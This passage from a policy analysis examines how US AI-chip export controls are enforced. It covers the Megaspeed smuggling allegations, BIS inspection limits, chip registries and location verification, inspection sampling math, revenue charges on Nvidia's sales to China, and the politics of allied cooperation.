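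Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found "no evidence" of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has since hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported on December 9 that Megaspeed denied any connection to the new indictment, which charges three individuals but not the company.

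The inspections and the police search do not necessarily contradict each other, because inspectors who find the right chips in a Malaysian building learn nothing about chips that went to Indonesia. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the serial numbers of all the chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed with those of the chips Megaspeed can show today. A good census would provide that comparison, which nobody has published.

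### How much can BIS inspect?

BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2025, and one of them covered both Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS completes roughly 1,500 end-use checks a year, with help from embassy staff and agents who travel from the United States. Those checks are spread across all the goods it controls, including machine tools and aircraft parts. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2025, a fortieth of the value of the chips that Megaspeed alone allegedly diverted. Congress has since increased that budget.

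In an end-use check, an official visits the buyer before or after delivery, looks at the paperwork and compares serial numbers. American officials have no police powers in Singapore or Jakarta, so they need the host government's consent and cannot force their way in. If the chips are gone, the officials can stop future sales to the buyer and ask the local police for help.

More officers would help BIS check the many buyers, but visits can also come too late. Agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, so most of the sales had already been made. BIS needs a way to notice suspicious orders earlier, or at least to know which of its 1,500 visits are worth making.

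### Following chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing an international AI agreement. Almost all combine several methods, because each gives officials only part of the information they need.

| Method | What officials can learn | What they can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production tracking | How many chips each factory made and who received them | Anything that happens after delivery | Manufacturers keep records, but no government combines them |
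| Ownership and location registry | Who should have each chip, and where | False entries | Simple technology, but companies need a legal duty to report |
| Inspections | Whether the listed chips are really there | Undeclared sites and past use | Already in use on a small scale |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Who rents the chips | Front companies and customers who use several providers | Possible within a few years |
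| Financial intelligence | Who pays for the chips | Payments that look like normal trade | Banks already report suspicious payments |
| Location checks on the chip | Whether a chip is near its declared site | Who uses it | Nvidia offers optional software |

Production tracking is practical because few companies make the parts. TSMC makes most AI processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Officials could check one company's figures against another's and ask for an explanation of any large difference. For example, an H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so if memory makers delivered five million stacks for H100s, TSMC should have finished about a million chips, minus some that failed.

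A registry would continue the record after the chips leave the factory. Nvidia would enter each chip's serial number, and the server maker, distributor and data center would in turn confirm receiving it. If Megaspeed's chips did go to Indonesia, its subsidiary there would have had to confirm their arrival and give an address. The subsidiary could have lied, but inspectors would have had a specific claim to check. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry, and six include production tracking.

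Koopmanschap and Barten judge that full tracking, with strict controls on transfers, could currently keep new chips from being diverted. As a last resort, governments could halt production at the few factories involved. But they consider only whether this is technically possible, and leave aside serious obstacles in law, commerce and sovereignty. TSMC's customers would not want foreign officials to see their orders, and no American president would lightly halt production of Nvidia's chips.

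Chips that have already disappeared are much harder to find, and a registry that started in 2027 would miss many of those smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate large data centers that house 15 percent of the world's leading AI chips. Satellites reliably reveal facilities above about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with 10,000 H100s (or about 5,000, if cooling and networking bring the total to 2 kilowatts per chip). Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer public records. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as developers learn to do more with less hardware.

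### Checking customers and payments

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work takes, because they need this information for billing. Ansari rates these records as ready for official use, but rates identity checks one step lower, as "near-term", because providers do not coordinate. A customer that one company turns away can split its work among several others.

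Software can also help identify what the chips are being used for. Ansari cites a test in which classifiers distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power consumption and memory traffic. The users in that test were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested such software on users who are. Even with 95 percent accuracy, a provider with 1,000 jobs a day would misclassify about 50 of them. BIS now requires data centers to make a harder distinction than the one in that test, because they have to know whether a Chinese customer is running a commercial recommender system or some other AI model.

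Chip sellers should check customers too. Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days, which suggests that it did little research first, although it may already have known the people involved. A blacklist gives sellers only limited help. The United States blacklisted the Chinese company Inspur in 2023 but not Aivres, a Californian server maker owned by Inspur (Pao 2026, *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*).

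Financial intelligence appears in only two of the eight proposals, which seems too few. An order for 10,000 chips costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which a buyer can hardly pay in cash. In 2022 the US Treasury and BIS began asking banks to flag suspected evasion of export controls, at first mainly in trade with Russia. A bank that saw billions in deposits from an Alibaba unit arrive at a young Singapore company could have asked who the chips were for. But Alibaba might have been prepaying for rented computing. Investigators can use such payments to decide where to look, but the payments rarely prove a crime.

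### Location software and the Chip Security Act

A server can check a chip's location by timing its replies. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Singapore and Shanghai are about 3,800 kilometers apart, so a signal needs at least 38 milliseconds to travel from a server in Singapore to a chip in Shanghai and back. If a chip answers in 3 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometers of the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key, or another chip could answer for it.

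Nvidia has built software that can verify where its chips are. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) describes it as an optional update that uses the chips' confidential-computing features, which can protect data and prove a chip's identity. Data center operators can also use it to monitor their chips' power use and temperature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. MEXC reports that Nvidia says the software has no remote "kill switch". The software can help an honest company find its own missing chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

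The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory. As drafted, it would require a way to track chips through inspections of facilities, statements from companies or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The act's effect would depend on which option officials chose, because written statements would add little to the paperwork that BIS already collects.

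The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster is not a neutral witness, but Nvidia's own software makes his account plausible. The industry has a better case on reliability, because showing that a cooperative customer can locate its chips is much easier than building a system that works against someone trying to defeat it.

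The act is close to becoming law. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defense bill's negotiated text on December 8. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg, Congress was expected to pass the bill within days, but it had not done so by December 9.

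### How many chips must inspectors check?

Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and 2,000 of them are missing. Inspectors don't know this and can't check every chip, so they pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Each pick has a 98 percent chance of landing on a chip that is there. The chance that all *n* picks do so is about 0.98^n, and the inspectors want this to be at most 5 percent:

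0.98^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

They therefore need to check 149 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The total number of chips hardly matters. If the company had a million chips and the same 2 percent were missing, 149 would still be enough. The share that is missing matters a great deal:

| Missing chips out of 100,000 | Chips to check for a 95 percent chance |
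|---|---|
| 2,000 | 149 |
| 200 | About 1,500 |
| 20 | About 13,900 |

If the inspectors found one chip missing, they would not know how many others were missing. To estimate that number to within about 500, they would need to check nearly 3,000 chips.

The calculation assumes that the register is complete. If a company never registered 2,000 of its chips, inspectors could check every entry and find nothing wrong. The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose which chips to check and can see them before the company has time to move others into place.

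They must also draw individual chips from the whole register, because thieves usually take whole servers. Checking all eight chips in each of 19 servers, 152 chips in total, would be quicker. But if 250 of the company's 12,500 servers are missing, a random sample of 19 has only about a 32 percent chance of including one of them. For a good chance of finding the theft, the inspectors would have to pick about 148 servers, though they could check just one chip in each.

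Finally, the inspectors must be able to recognize fakes. If they noticed only half of the replicas put in place of missing chips, they would need a sample of about 300, and no sample would be large enough if they noticed none. The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case show why reading a label is not enough. Inspectors could instead switch the machine on and use the chip's secret key to verify its identity.

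A sample of 149 chips is small enough for even BIS to inspect if all the chips are in one place. If they are spread over 40 data centers in six countries, the inspectors may need dozens of visits and each government's consent.

### What a partner government adds

Indonesia's police could enter Megaspeed's premises without the company's invitation, which American agents could not. Ang reports that Malaysian customs officials have begun using import and export records that BIS does not have to check whether chips that entered the country have left again. Courts can also order banks and phone companies to hand over evidence and can send smugglers to prison.

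These powers depend on local law. Breaking an American export rule is not in itself a crime in Singapore, so in February 2025 prosecutors there charged three men with fraud for misleading suppliers about where servers would go. Singapore's authorities have also confirmed that they are investigating Megaspeed for suspected fraud. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit and give 30 days' notice before exporting American AI chips or sending them through the country, so a company that secretly ships the chips to China now breaks Malaysian law as well as American law.

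Under purely national controls, a partner can refuse or delay such help. American agents inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, but Indonesian police did not search its subsidiary until the following year, which left at least six months for anyone who wanted to move the chips. A bilateral agreement could set a deadline for searches and require a permit like Malaysia's. A multilateral one could also let partners contact each other directly, so that Malaysian customs officers who saw a shipment leave for Jakarta could ask their Indonesian colleagues whether it had arrived.

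Some governments do not want these checks to happen. BIS can check a buyer in China only with the approval of the Chinese commerce ministry. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which means extra paperwork and no license exceptions. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to its main blacklist, the Entity List. This gives the company a reason to press its government to allow the check. But a buyer that already has all the chips it wants loses little by being listed, and BIS has no way to get the chips back.

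A friendly government may also have mixed motives. Soeriaatmadja describes a data center campus planned for the Indonesian island of Batam, which is due to receive up to 170,000 chips in 2027. Indonesia has good reason to investigate smuggling, because it could lose that supply if Washington thinks it tolerates smuggling, but it could also lose the supply if an investigation finds too much smuggling.

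The exporting country may also be reluctant to investigate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune, while the department says it has been investigating since 2024. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because only the US government and Nvidia have most of the relevant records. A registry shared by several governments would make it harder for one department to overlook a problem.

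### Chips that stay where they belong

Officials could know where every chip is and still not know who uses it. In the nearly two years up to February 2026, Aivres sold at least $5.6 billion of technology to buyers in Southeast Asia. More than half of that was for computers with Blackwell chips. Pao, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that these machines ultimately served Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba. If the machines stayed in Southeast Asia, the buyers would have passed every location check honestly, and inspectors would have found nothing missing.

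Until November 2026, officials had little legal reason to ask who was renting such chips. BIS now requires a license to rent more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power to Chinese companies. To enforce that rule, it has to know who each customer is and how much computing power they use.

Meters on the chips could eventually help with the second question. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power consumption, but their designers made them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest operator. Better protected meters exist only as designs. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If work began now, enough chips would have them between 2032 and 2034.

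A meter would still not identify the customer. Suppose a Singapore company rents 800 H100s in Johor and secretly lets a firm in Beijing use their computing power. The registry lists the right owner, the chips respond from the right place, and the data center bills the Singapore company. Discovering the Beijing firm requires finding out who owns or pays the Singapore company, which its bank and the Singapore authorities are best placed to do.

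## What happens when chip access is tied to trade and investment?

The governments that could help find smuggled chips, such as Singapore's and Malaysia's, also negotiate with Washington over tariffs, investment and purchases. Once chip access is part of those negotiations, either side can offer a concession in one area in return for a gain in another. This practice, called trade linkage, has become a regular part of American chip policy since 2025 and affects China and close allies as well as the Gulf states.

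### Investing in America to buy chips at home

In its 2025 deal, the UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. A 1-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi therefore requires at least another gigawatt in America, and the full campus would require at least five. The UAE also pledged about $1.4 trillion for American energy and AI projects over ten years, according to Fudan University. That is roughly two and a half times the country's annual economic output, so it may well invest less.

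Matching investment has some security value. A one-to-one match prevents a foreign project from shifting the balance of computing power away from the United States, much as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done by making American cloud companies keep half their AI computing power at home. The investment also puts Emirati property within reach of American courts, which gives the UAE more to lose if it helps smugglers. But it does not guard the chips in Abu Dhabi, and a rich government can meet the condition whether or not it is trustworthy.

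The investment condition is a small burden for a country with more oil money than it can spend at home, because the investor owns what it builds in America and can earn a return. It would be a larger burden for others. The draft rule of early 2026 would have made investment part of the talks over any project of more than about 200,000 GB300 chips, even in allied countries. That many chips would cost $6.2 billion at the H100's 2025 price, and a GB300 costs more than an H100. If the draft had copied the UAE's one-to-one ratio, a British company with a project that size would have had to spend another $6.2 billion on chips in the United States, plus the cost of a second set of buildings.

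Saif Khan, the former Biden official, worried that the administration wanted the draft's worldwide license requirement as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". The investment condition supports his suspicion, because a rule against smuggling would normally demand more from risky buyers than from safe ones. If buyers could have offered investment instead of security guarantees, as one report suggested, a country could have obtained the chips without agreeing to protect them.

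### A charge on sales to China

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China if it gave the US government 15 percent of the revenue. AMD accepted the same terms for its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies. But Fortune (2025) reported that later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had only expressed an "expectation" of payment and had published no regulation. In December Trump extended the idea to the H200, a more powerful chip, and raised the share to 25 percent.

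The administration collects the 25 percent as an import duty. Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors* (2026), a presidential proclamation, imposed it on certain advanced chips from January 15, 2026. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs, consumer products and government use, so the duty falls almost entirely on chips headed to another country. Companies can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

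The duty applies to H200s bound for China because the January license rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test them first. Suppose a batch goes from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to California, and customs values each chip at $31,000. The importer owes $7,750 per chip when the batch arrives. The laboratory tests a sample, and the batch then goes to Shanghai. The importer would owe nothing if the chips stayed in a Texas data center or went straight from Taiwan to Poland. Fritz (2026) points out in *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax* that the United States has no H200 factories for a tariff to protect.

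The arrangement raised some money, but only briefly. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports that very few H200s had reached China by July. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If customs valued them at their sale price, the duty came to about $600 million. On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more. She gave no reason, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing was restricting imports and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. At $31,000 each, those chips would be worth $18.6 billion, so Nvidia had probably not yet counted most of them as sales.

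Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected that the 15 percent arrangement signaled to China and US allies that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The Progressive Policy Institute took no position on whether China should get the H20 but wanted officials to base the decision on "objective national security criteria". A percentage charge makes that harder, because the government earns more when it approves more sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressured his staff to speed up H200 approvals. If he did, revenue may not have been the reason, because the president had also promised the sales after a summit with Xi Jinping.

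The Tax Policy Center warned that the 15 percent charge would encourage smuggling and push China to make its own chips. It probably would, compared with untaxed sales, because anyone who can smuggle an H200 for less than $7,750 can undercut the legal price. But the realistic alternative for the H200 was a near-total ban, which would leave smugglers with no legal competition and give Chinese companies even more reason to buy domestic chips.

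### Is the charge legal?

The Export Clause of the US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court reads this ban broadly, although Reason (2025) notes that it allows a genuine user fee, which pays for a service the government provides. In the best-known modern case, described by Tom's Hardware, an exporter in 1998 challenged a harbor charge that the government defended as a user fee. The charge was 0.125 percent of a cargo's value, compared with 25 percent for the H200 duty. The court struck down the harbor charge for exports because the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbor.

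The Export Clause applies less clearly to the H20 than to the H200. Nvidia could ship H20s to China directly from Taiwan, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether the clause protects goods that never leave from American soil. H200s must go through the United States for testing before they reach China. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that this detour strengthens the case against the charge, even though it lets officials call the charge an import duty. The Supreme Court has disregarded such labels before. In 1915 it struck down a tax on insurance for export voyages, although the tax did not fall on the goods themselves.

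The Export Control Reform Act also bans any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Former officials told Export Compliance Daily that the 15 percent arrangement might violate this ban, and a BIS official replied that the licenses did not mention the payment. The administration has a better defense for the 25 percent duty, because customs collects it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. Dong replies that the duty is still the price of a license, and that a president worried about dependence on foreign chips would not exempt nearly all the chips that Americans use.

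No court had ruled on either charge when Dong wrote in January 2026. Nvidia, the obvious plaintiff, called the new arrangement "a thoughtful balance", and Fritz suspects that companies fear retaliation if they sue. Dong lists others who could sue, including cloud companies that might lose Chinese customers, American buyers who face shortages, and states that lose tax revenue. California, for example, taxes a company's profit in proportion to the share of its sales made in the state. If the duty cut Nvidia's profit by $600 million and a tenth of its sales counted as Californian, the state's 8.84 percent tax would bring in about $5.3 million less. A specific loss of this kind can be enough to bring a case, even though the sum is tiny for California.

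### What do world trade rules allow?

World trade law treats exports in almost the reverse way from the U.S. Constitution, which forbids export taxes but allows export licensing. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, generally forbids members to restrict exports through quotas or licenses but lets them tax exports. The license requirement for AI chips therefore needs an exception under GATT, while an openly declared export tax would not. The import duty needs an exception too, because the United States has promised WTO members zero tariffs on semiconductors.

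Washington relies on the agreement's security exception. It lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, such as trade that supplies a foreign military or an emergency in international relations. For decades governments disagreed about whether anyone could review a government's use of the exception. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could check whether the circumstances existed and whether the government had acted in good faith. Russia won that case. In 2022 panels rejected the United States' use of the exception to defend its steel and aluminum tariffs, which the president had imposed under Section 232, the same law used for the chip duty.

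China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, but no panel has ruled on them. A ruling might change little. The United States appealed the steel decisions to an appeals body that has lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019 because Washington blocks appointments. The decisions therefore have no binding force. Countries used to take such complaints more seriously. China dropped its export quotas on rare earths after losing a case in 2014, and Congress changed tax breaks for exporters after foreign complaints (Fortune, 2025).

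Still, a government that sells exceptions to a security rule weakens its defense of that rule, since a panel could ask why a 25 percent payment makes a dangerous chip acceptable to export. Allies may ask the same question. The Dutch government, for example, restricts ASML's sales to China on security grounds and has to justify the lost revenue at home. In a Lawfare discussion of the H20 arrangement, experts warned that it could endanger the international coalition behind the controls.

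### A blacklist rule suspended for a truce

BIS's main blacklist, the Entity List, names individual companies, so a listed company can often keep buying through a subsidiary with another name. At the end of September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms, according to the Federal Register (2025). The rule adds listed firms' shares together, so if one owns 30 percent of a company in Singapore and another owns 25 percent, the restrictions apply to that company.

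The rule affected AI chips less than other goods, because exporters already needed a license to sell the chips to any subsidiary of a Chinese parent. It also mattered more for companies like the one in Singapore, which might have no single Chinese parent.

Ten days later, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. These metals go into magnets, lasers and chipmaking machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. The new controls resembled the American foreign direct product rule, with case-by-case review when the metals were meant for advanced chips. China had already restricted some rare earths in April in response to American tariffs. At the end of October, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. BIS suspended its affiliates rule for a year from November 10, and China suspended its October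 controls.

The affiliates rule was due to return automatically on November 10, 2026. Trump and Xi extended the truce by two months at their September summit in Washington, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then extended its suspension of the rule through January 10, 2027. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) gives no reason and does not mention China, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce. The Chinese government extended several of its own suspensions in the same month.

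| Measure | Introduced | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted companies | September 2025 | January 10, 2027 |
| Chinese ban on exports of dual-use goods (with civilian and military uses) to 16 US entities | April 2025 | About January 10, 2027 |
| Chinese ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | January 27, 2027 |

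*China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (Xinhua, 2026) states that the second measure in the table implements an understanding from the trade talks. *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (王, 2026) gives the dates for the metals, which manufacturers use in semiconductors, fiber optics and ammunition.

In 2025 BIS promised to keep evaluating the security risk from affiliates during the suspension. When it extended the suspension a year later, it reported no findings and said it had not yet considered the public comments on the rule. If the truce ends in January, exporters will have to start investigating their customers' owners, even if nothing about those customers has changed. If the truce continues, a blacklisted company can keep using subsidiaries that BIS thought dangerous enough to restrict in 2025.

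The truce has not prevented every new control. BIS's rule on remote access took effect on November 19, and five days later China announced that it would still extend the suspension for gallium and the other metals. But China has kept its leverage. In September the White House was still pressing it to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels".

### Threats against countries that tolerate evasion

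In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It might restrict imports from them, require more licenses for their chips, or downgrade their status in the export control system. It could also blacklist the people and companies involved. Most of these penalties apply to the trade in which the evasion occurred, but import restrictions could hurt unrelated businesses, such as a Malaysian furniture maker.

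In the Toshiba Machine case, Congress enforced export controls by banning imports from the companies responsible for the violations. The new threat covers whole countries, and the rule's summary doesn't explain how officials would decide that a government tolerates evasion or which law would let them restrict that country's exports.

A threat this broad may work, because the United States is one of Malaysia's largest export markets and selling chips to smugglers is worth far less to the country. But it could also discourage governments from investigating and reporting smuggling, since a government that searches warehouses and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. BIS could avoid this by promising not to penalize a government that reports smuggling and prosecutes the people behind it, and by imposing import restrictions only after a government has ignored specific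 evidence for a set period.

### Can linkage make controls stronger?

Compliance costs money, and chip access alone may not be worth the expense to every government. Customs officers have to trace shipments and police have to search data centers, often against the wishes of local companies. Tariff relief or investment can compensate governments for this, as American aid did for CoCom's members in the early Cold War. The UAE's ties to Washington include far more than chips, which probably made it easier for the Emirati government to accept the removal of Huawei equipment.

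The charge on sales to China could also pay for enforcement. The estimated $600 million from one quarter is three times the BIS budget for fiscal 2025. However, the proclamation does not give BIS any of the money, so Congress would have to do that. Congress could also replace the duty with a fixed fee that covers the cost of inspections. Such a fee would be much easier to defend under the Export Clause, but Congress would first have to amend its ban on license fees.

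Linkage also gives both sides more to lose. If a chip agreement stands alone, a buyer that already has its chips loses little by breaking it. It will hesitate if it would also lose tariff cuts or property abroad. Broad talks can also produce safety measures, as at the September summit, where the American and Chinese leaders agreed on a channel for discussing AI-related incidents.

These benefits don't require weakening any security condition. A government could offer investment or lower tariffs to a country that meets fixed rules on guarding chips and reporting where they are. The danger is that money or a trade concession could replace such a rule, as might have happened under the 2026 draft.

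### Do unilateral controls avoid this bargaining?

The cases involving China suggest that a government is no better able to keep chip controls out of trade talks when it writes the rules itself. No treaty gave China a say over the affiliates rule or the licensing of H200s, but it got the rule suspended by threatening to withhold rare earths, and Trump agreed to the H200 sales after a summit with Xi.

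Unilateral controls may be easier to trade away than multilateral ones. A president who wants a deal can change an American rule within days, but under a system like CoCom would need every other member's consent to approve a sale to Beijing. Countries can still bargain over shared rules. The United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India, but that took years and required public concessions from India.

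Congress could protect some controls by writing them into law, because a president cannot simply suspend a statute in exchange for rare earths. But someone would still have to enforce the law against the president. A 2018 statute bans license fees, and the administration asked Nvidia for 15 percent anyway.

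## Which governments would join, and would they stay?

Shared chip controls would be harder to trade away than American ones, but they would need Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to join and buyers to admit inspectors. So far the suppliers have moved toward American rules mostly under American pressure, and buyers have accepted those rules because they want the chips.

### How far have the suppliers aligned?

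In January 2023 American officials persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Japan has required licenses for 23 kinds of equipment since that July. Its rule does not name China, but it makes licensing easier for 42 other countries and regions. The Dutch government has withheld permission for ASML to ship extreme-ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. In September 2023 it began requiring licenses for the company's best deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type.

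The Dutch government tightened its controls again after the United States acted alone. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over some less advanced ASML machines because they contained American parts. Eleven months later the Dutch government began requiring its own licenses for them, so ASML could apply in The Hague instead of Washington. The restrictions are expensive for ASML, since China still bought about a third of its machines by value in 2025.

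BIS rewarded this cooperation in December 2024. When it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, it exempted equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, which hurt Samsung's sales to China. South Korea is in an awkward position because Samsung and SK Hynix also have large factories in China. Both could once bring American equipment into those factories under a standing authorization, but BIS replaced it at the end of 2025 with approvals that last a year.

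In 2024 investigators found that shell companies had ordered processors from TSMC on behalf of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The US Commerce Department told TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Taiwan took its largest step in June 2025, when it put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers.

Congress may soon press the allies harder. The MATCH Act, one of the three chip bills that senators agreed to attach to the annual defense bill, would give Japan and the Netherlands a deadline for tightening their controls. The act might produce quick results, but a government that restricts its own companies under threat has a reason to loosen those restrictions when the threat fades.

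Most of these allied controls cover chipmaking tools. The United States still largely decides who may buy finished AI chips, even when the chips never leave Asia.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The State Department launched Pax Silica, a grouping for AI supply chains, in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its declaration with the United States. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign then, and Taiwan took part as a guest. Qatar, the UAE and India signed early in 2026.

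The declaration's signatories agree to cooperate on minerals, energy, chips and data centers, and to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". The declaration is not legally binding and has no common control list, inspections or penalties. Signatories do not promise to refuse a sale that another signatory has refused.

Signing has not guaranteed good treatment either. Singapore was a founding signatory, but eleven months later BIS named it as one of five countries with a high risk of diversion. The UAE received its upgrade after signing, though BIS gave other reasons for it. The grouping may be useful as a place to discuss investment, and it could grow into something stricter, but the declaration does not currently require members to change how they license chips.

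### Why might a supplier cheat?

Suppose two supplier countries, A and B, could each earn $5 billion a year by selling chips to a rival. Each country's sales would also do $4 billion of damage to A's security and $4 billion to B's. The numbers are invented, and nobody can price security this way, but they show the problem. The table gives each country's yearly result in billions of dollars.

| | B holds back | B sells |
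|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: +1 |
| A sells | A: +1, B: −4 | A: −3, B: −3 |

If both sell, each earns $5 billion and suffers $8 billion in damage, $4 billion from its own sales and $4 billion from the other's, for a net loss of $3 billion. Both would be better off if neither sold, which would leave each at 0. But A gains $1 billion by selling whatever B does, because it moves from 0 to $1 billion if B doesn't sell and from −$4 billion to −$3 billion if B does. B faces the same choice, so without an agreement both sell.

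A penalty deters cheating if the cheater expects to lose more than the $1 billion it gains. If inspectors discover only half of all illegal sales, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion. Better verification therefore allows milder penalties, which members are more likely to accept and enforce.

Side payments help when one country feels less threatened than the other. Suppose each country's sales do only $3 billion of damage to B, so that B gains $2 billion by selling while A holds back. If A pays B $2.5 billion a year to hold back, B does better by accepting. A then loses $2.5 billion, slightly less than the $3 billion it loses when both sell. A could still gain $1 billion by selling secretly, so B would want the agreement to include a penalty as well as the payment.

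Because chip suppliers depend on one another, members could also guarantee each other's supplies and withdraw the guarantee from any member that cheats. If the guarantee was worth $2 billion a year to each member, holding back together would pay $2 billion and cheating alone would pay only $1 billion. But TSMC might not believe that ASML would cut it off, because losing its most important customer would hurt ASML badly.

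A country that cheats for three years before anyone notices gains $3 billion. If the other country then starts selling too, a loss of $3 billion in a single year wipes out that gain. Restraint can therefore last without a court or inspectorate if members expect to keep dealing with each other and discover cheating fairly soon. The other CoCom members took about three years to learn of Toshiba Machine's first sales.

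The example is simpler than the real market, where suppliers mostly make different products, but it shows why agreement on the threat matters so much. If the Dutch government thought China's progress in AI did the Netherlands little harm, American officials would have to rely on payments or pressure, and since 2023 they have mostly used pressure.

### How did the five newly restricted countries react?

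None of the four Southeast Asian governments on BIS's new list refused to cooperate. Singapore, where Megaspeed is based, said it does not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her government was prepared for the rule and would examine data centers more closely to keep Thailand from becoming a transshipment hub. Ang reports that Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its likely effects.

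Brazil, which Ang's roundup does not include, wants to attract data centers with tax breaks. One of its largest projects is a site in the state of Ceará for TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance founded. A license requirement for chips entering Brazil gives American officials a say over such projects from the start.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two days after BIS published the rule, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told the operators of the country's 117 approved projects to comply. He also planned to ask Washington what the rule required of data centers that serve third parties. He said he had received no evidence that the data centers' tenants had illegally re-exported chips.

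By December 1 Johari was complaining that Malaysia lacked the records to enforce the rule. He asked parliament how the Americans could expect enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and said he had asked them for a list of importers. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) adds that Malaysia told data centers not to deal with Megaspeed and six affiliates, which the United States had blacklisted in November. The permit Malaysia introduced in July 2025 covers chips that leave the country or pass through it, so officials could know little about those that stay. Before November, exporters also needed no American license to sell to most Malaysian buyers, so Nvidia probably has the best records.

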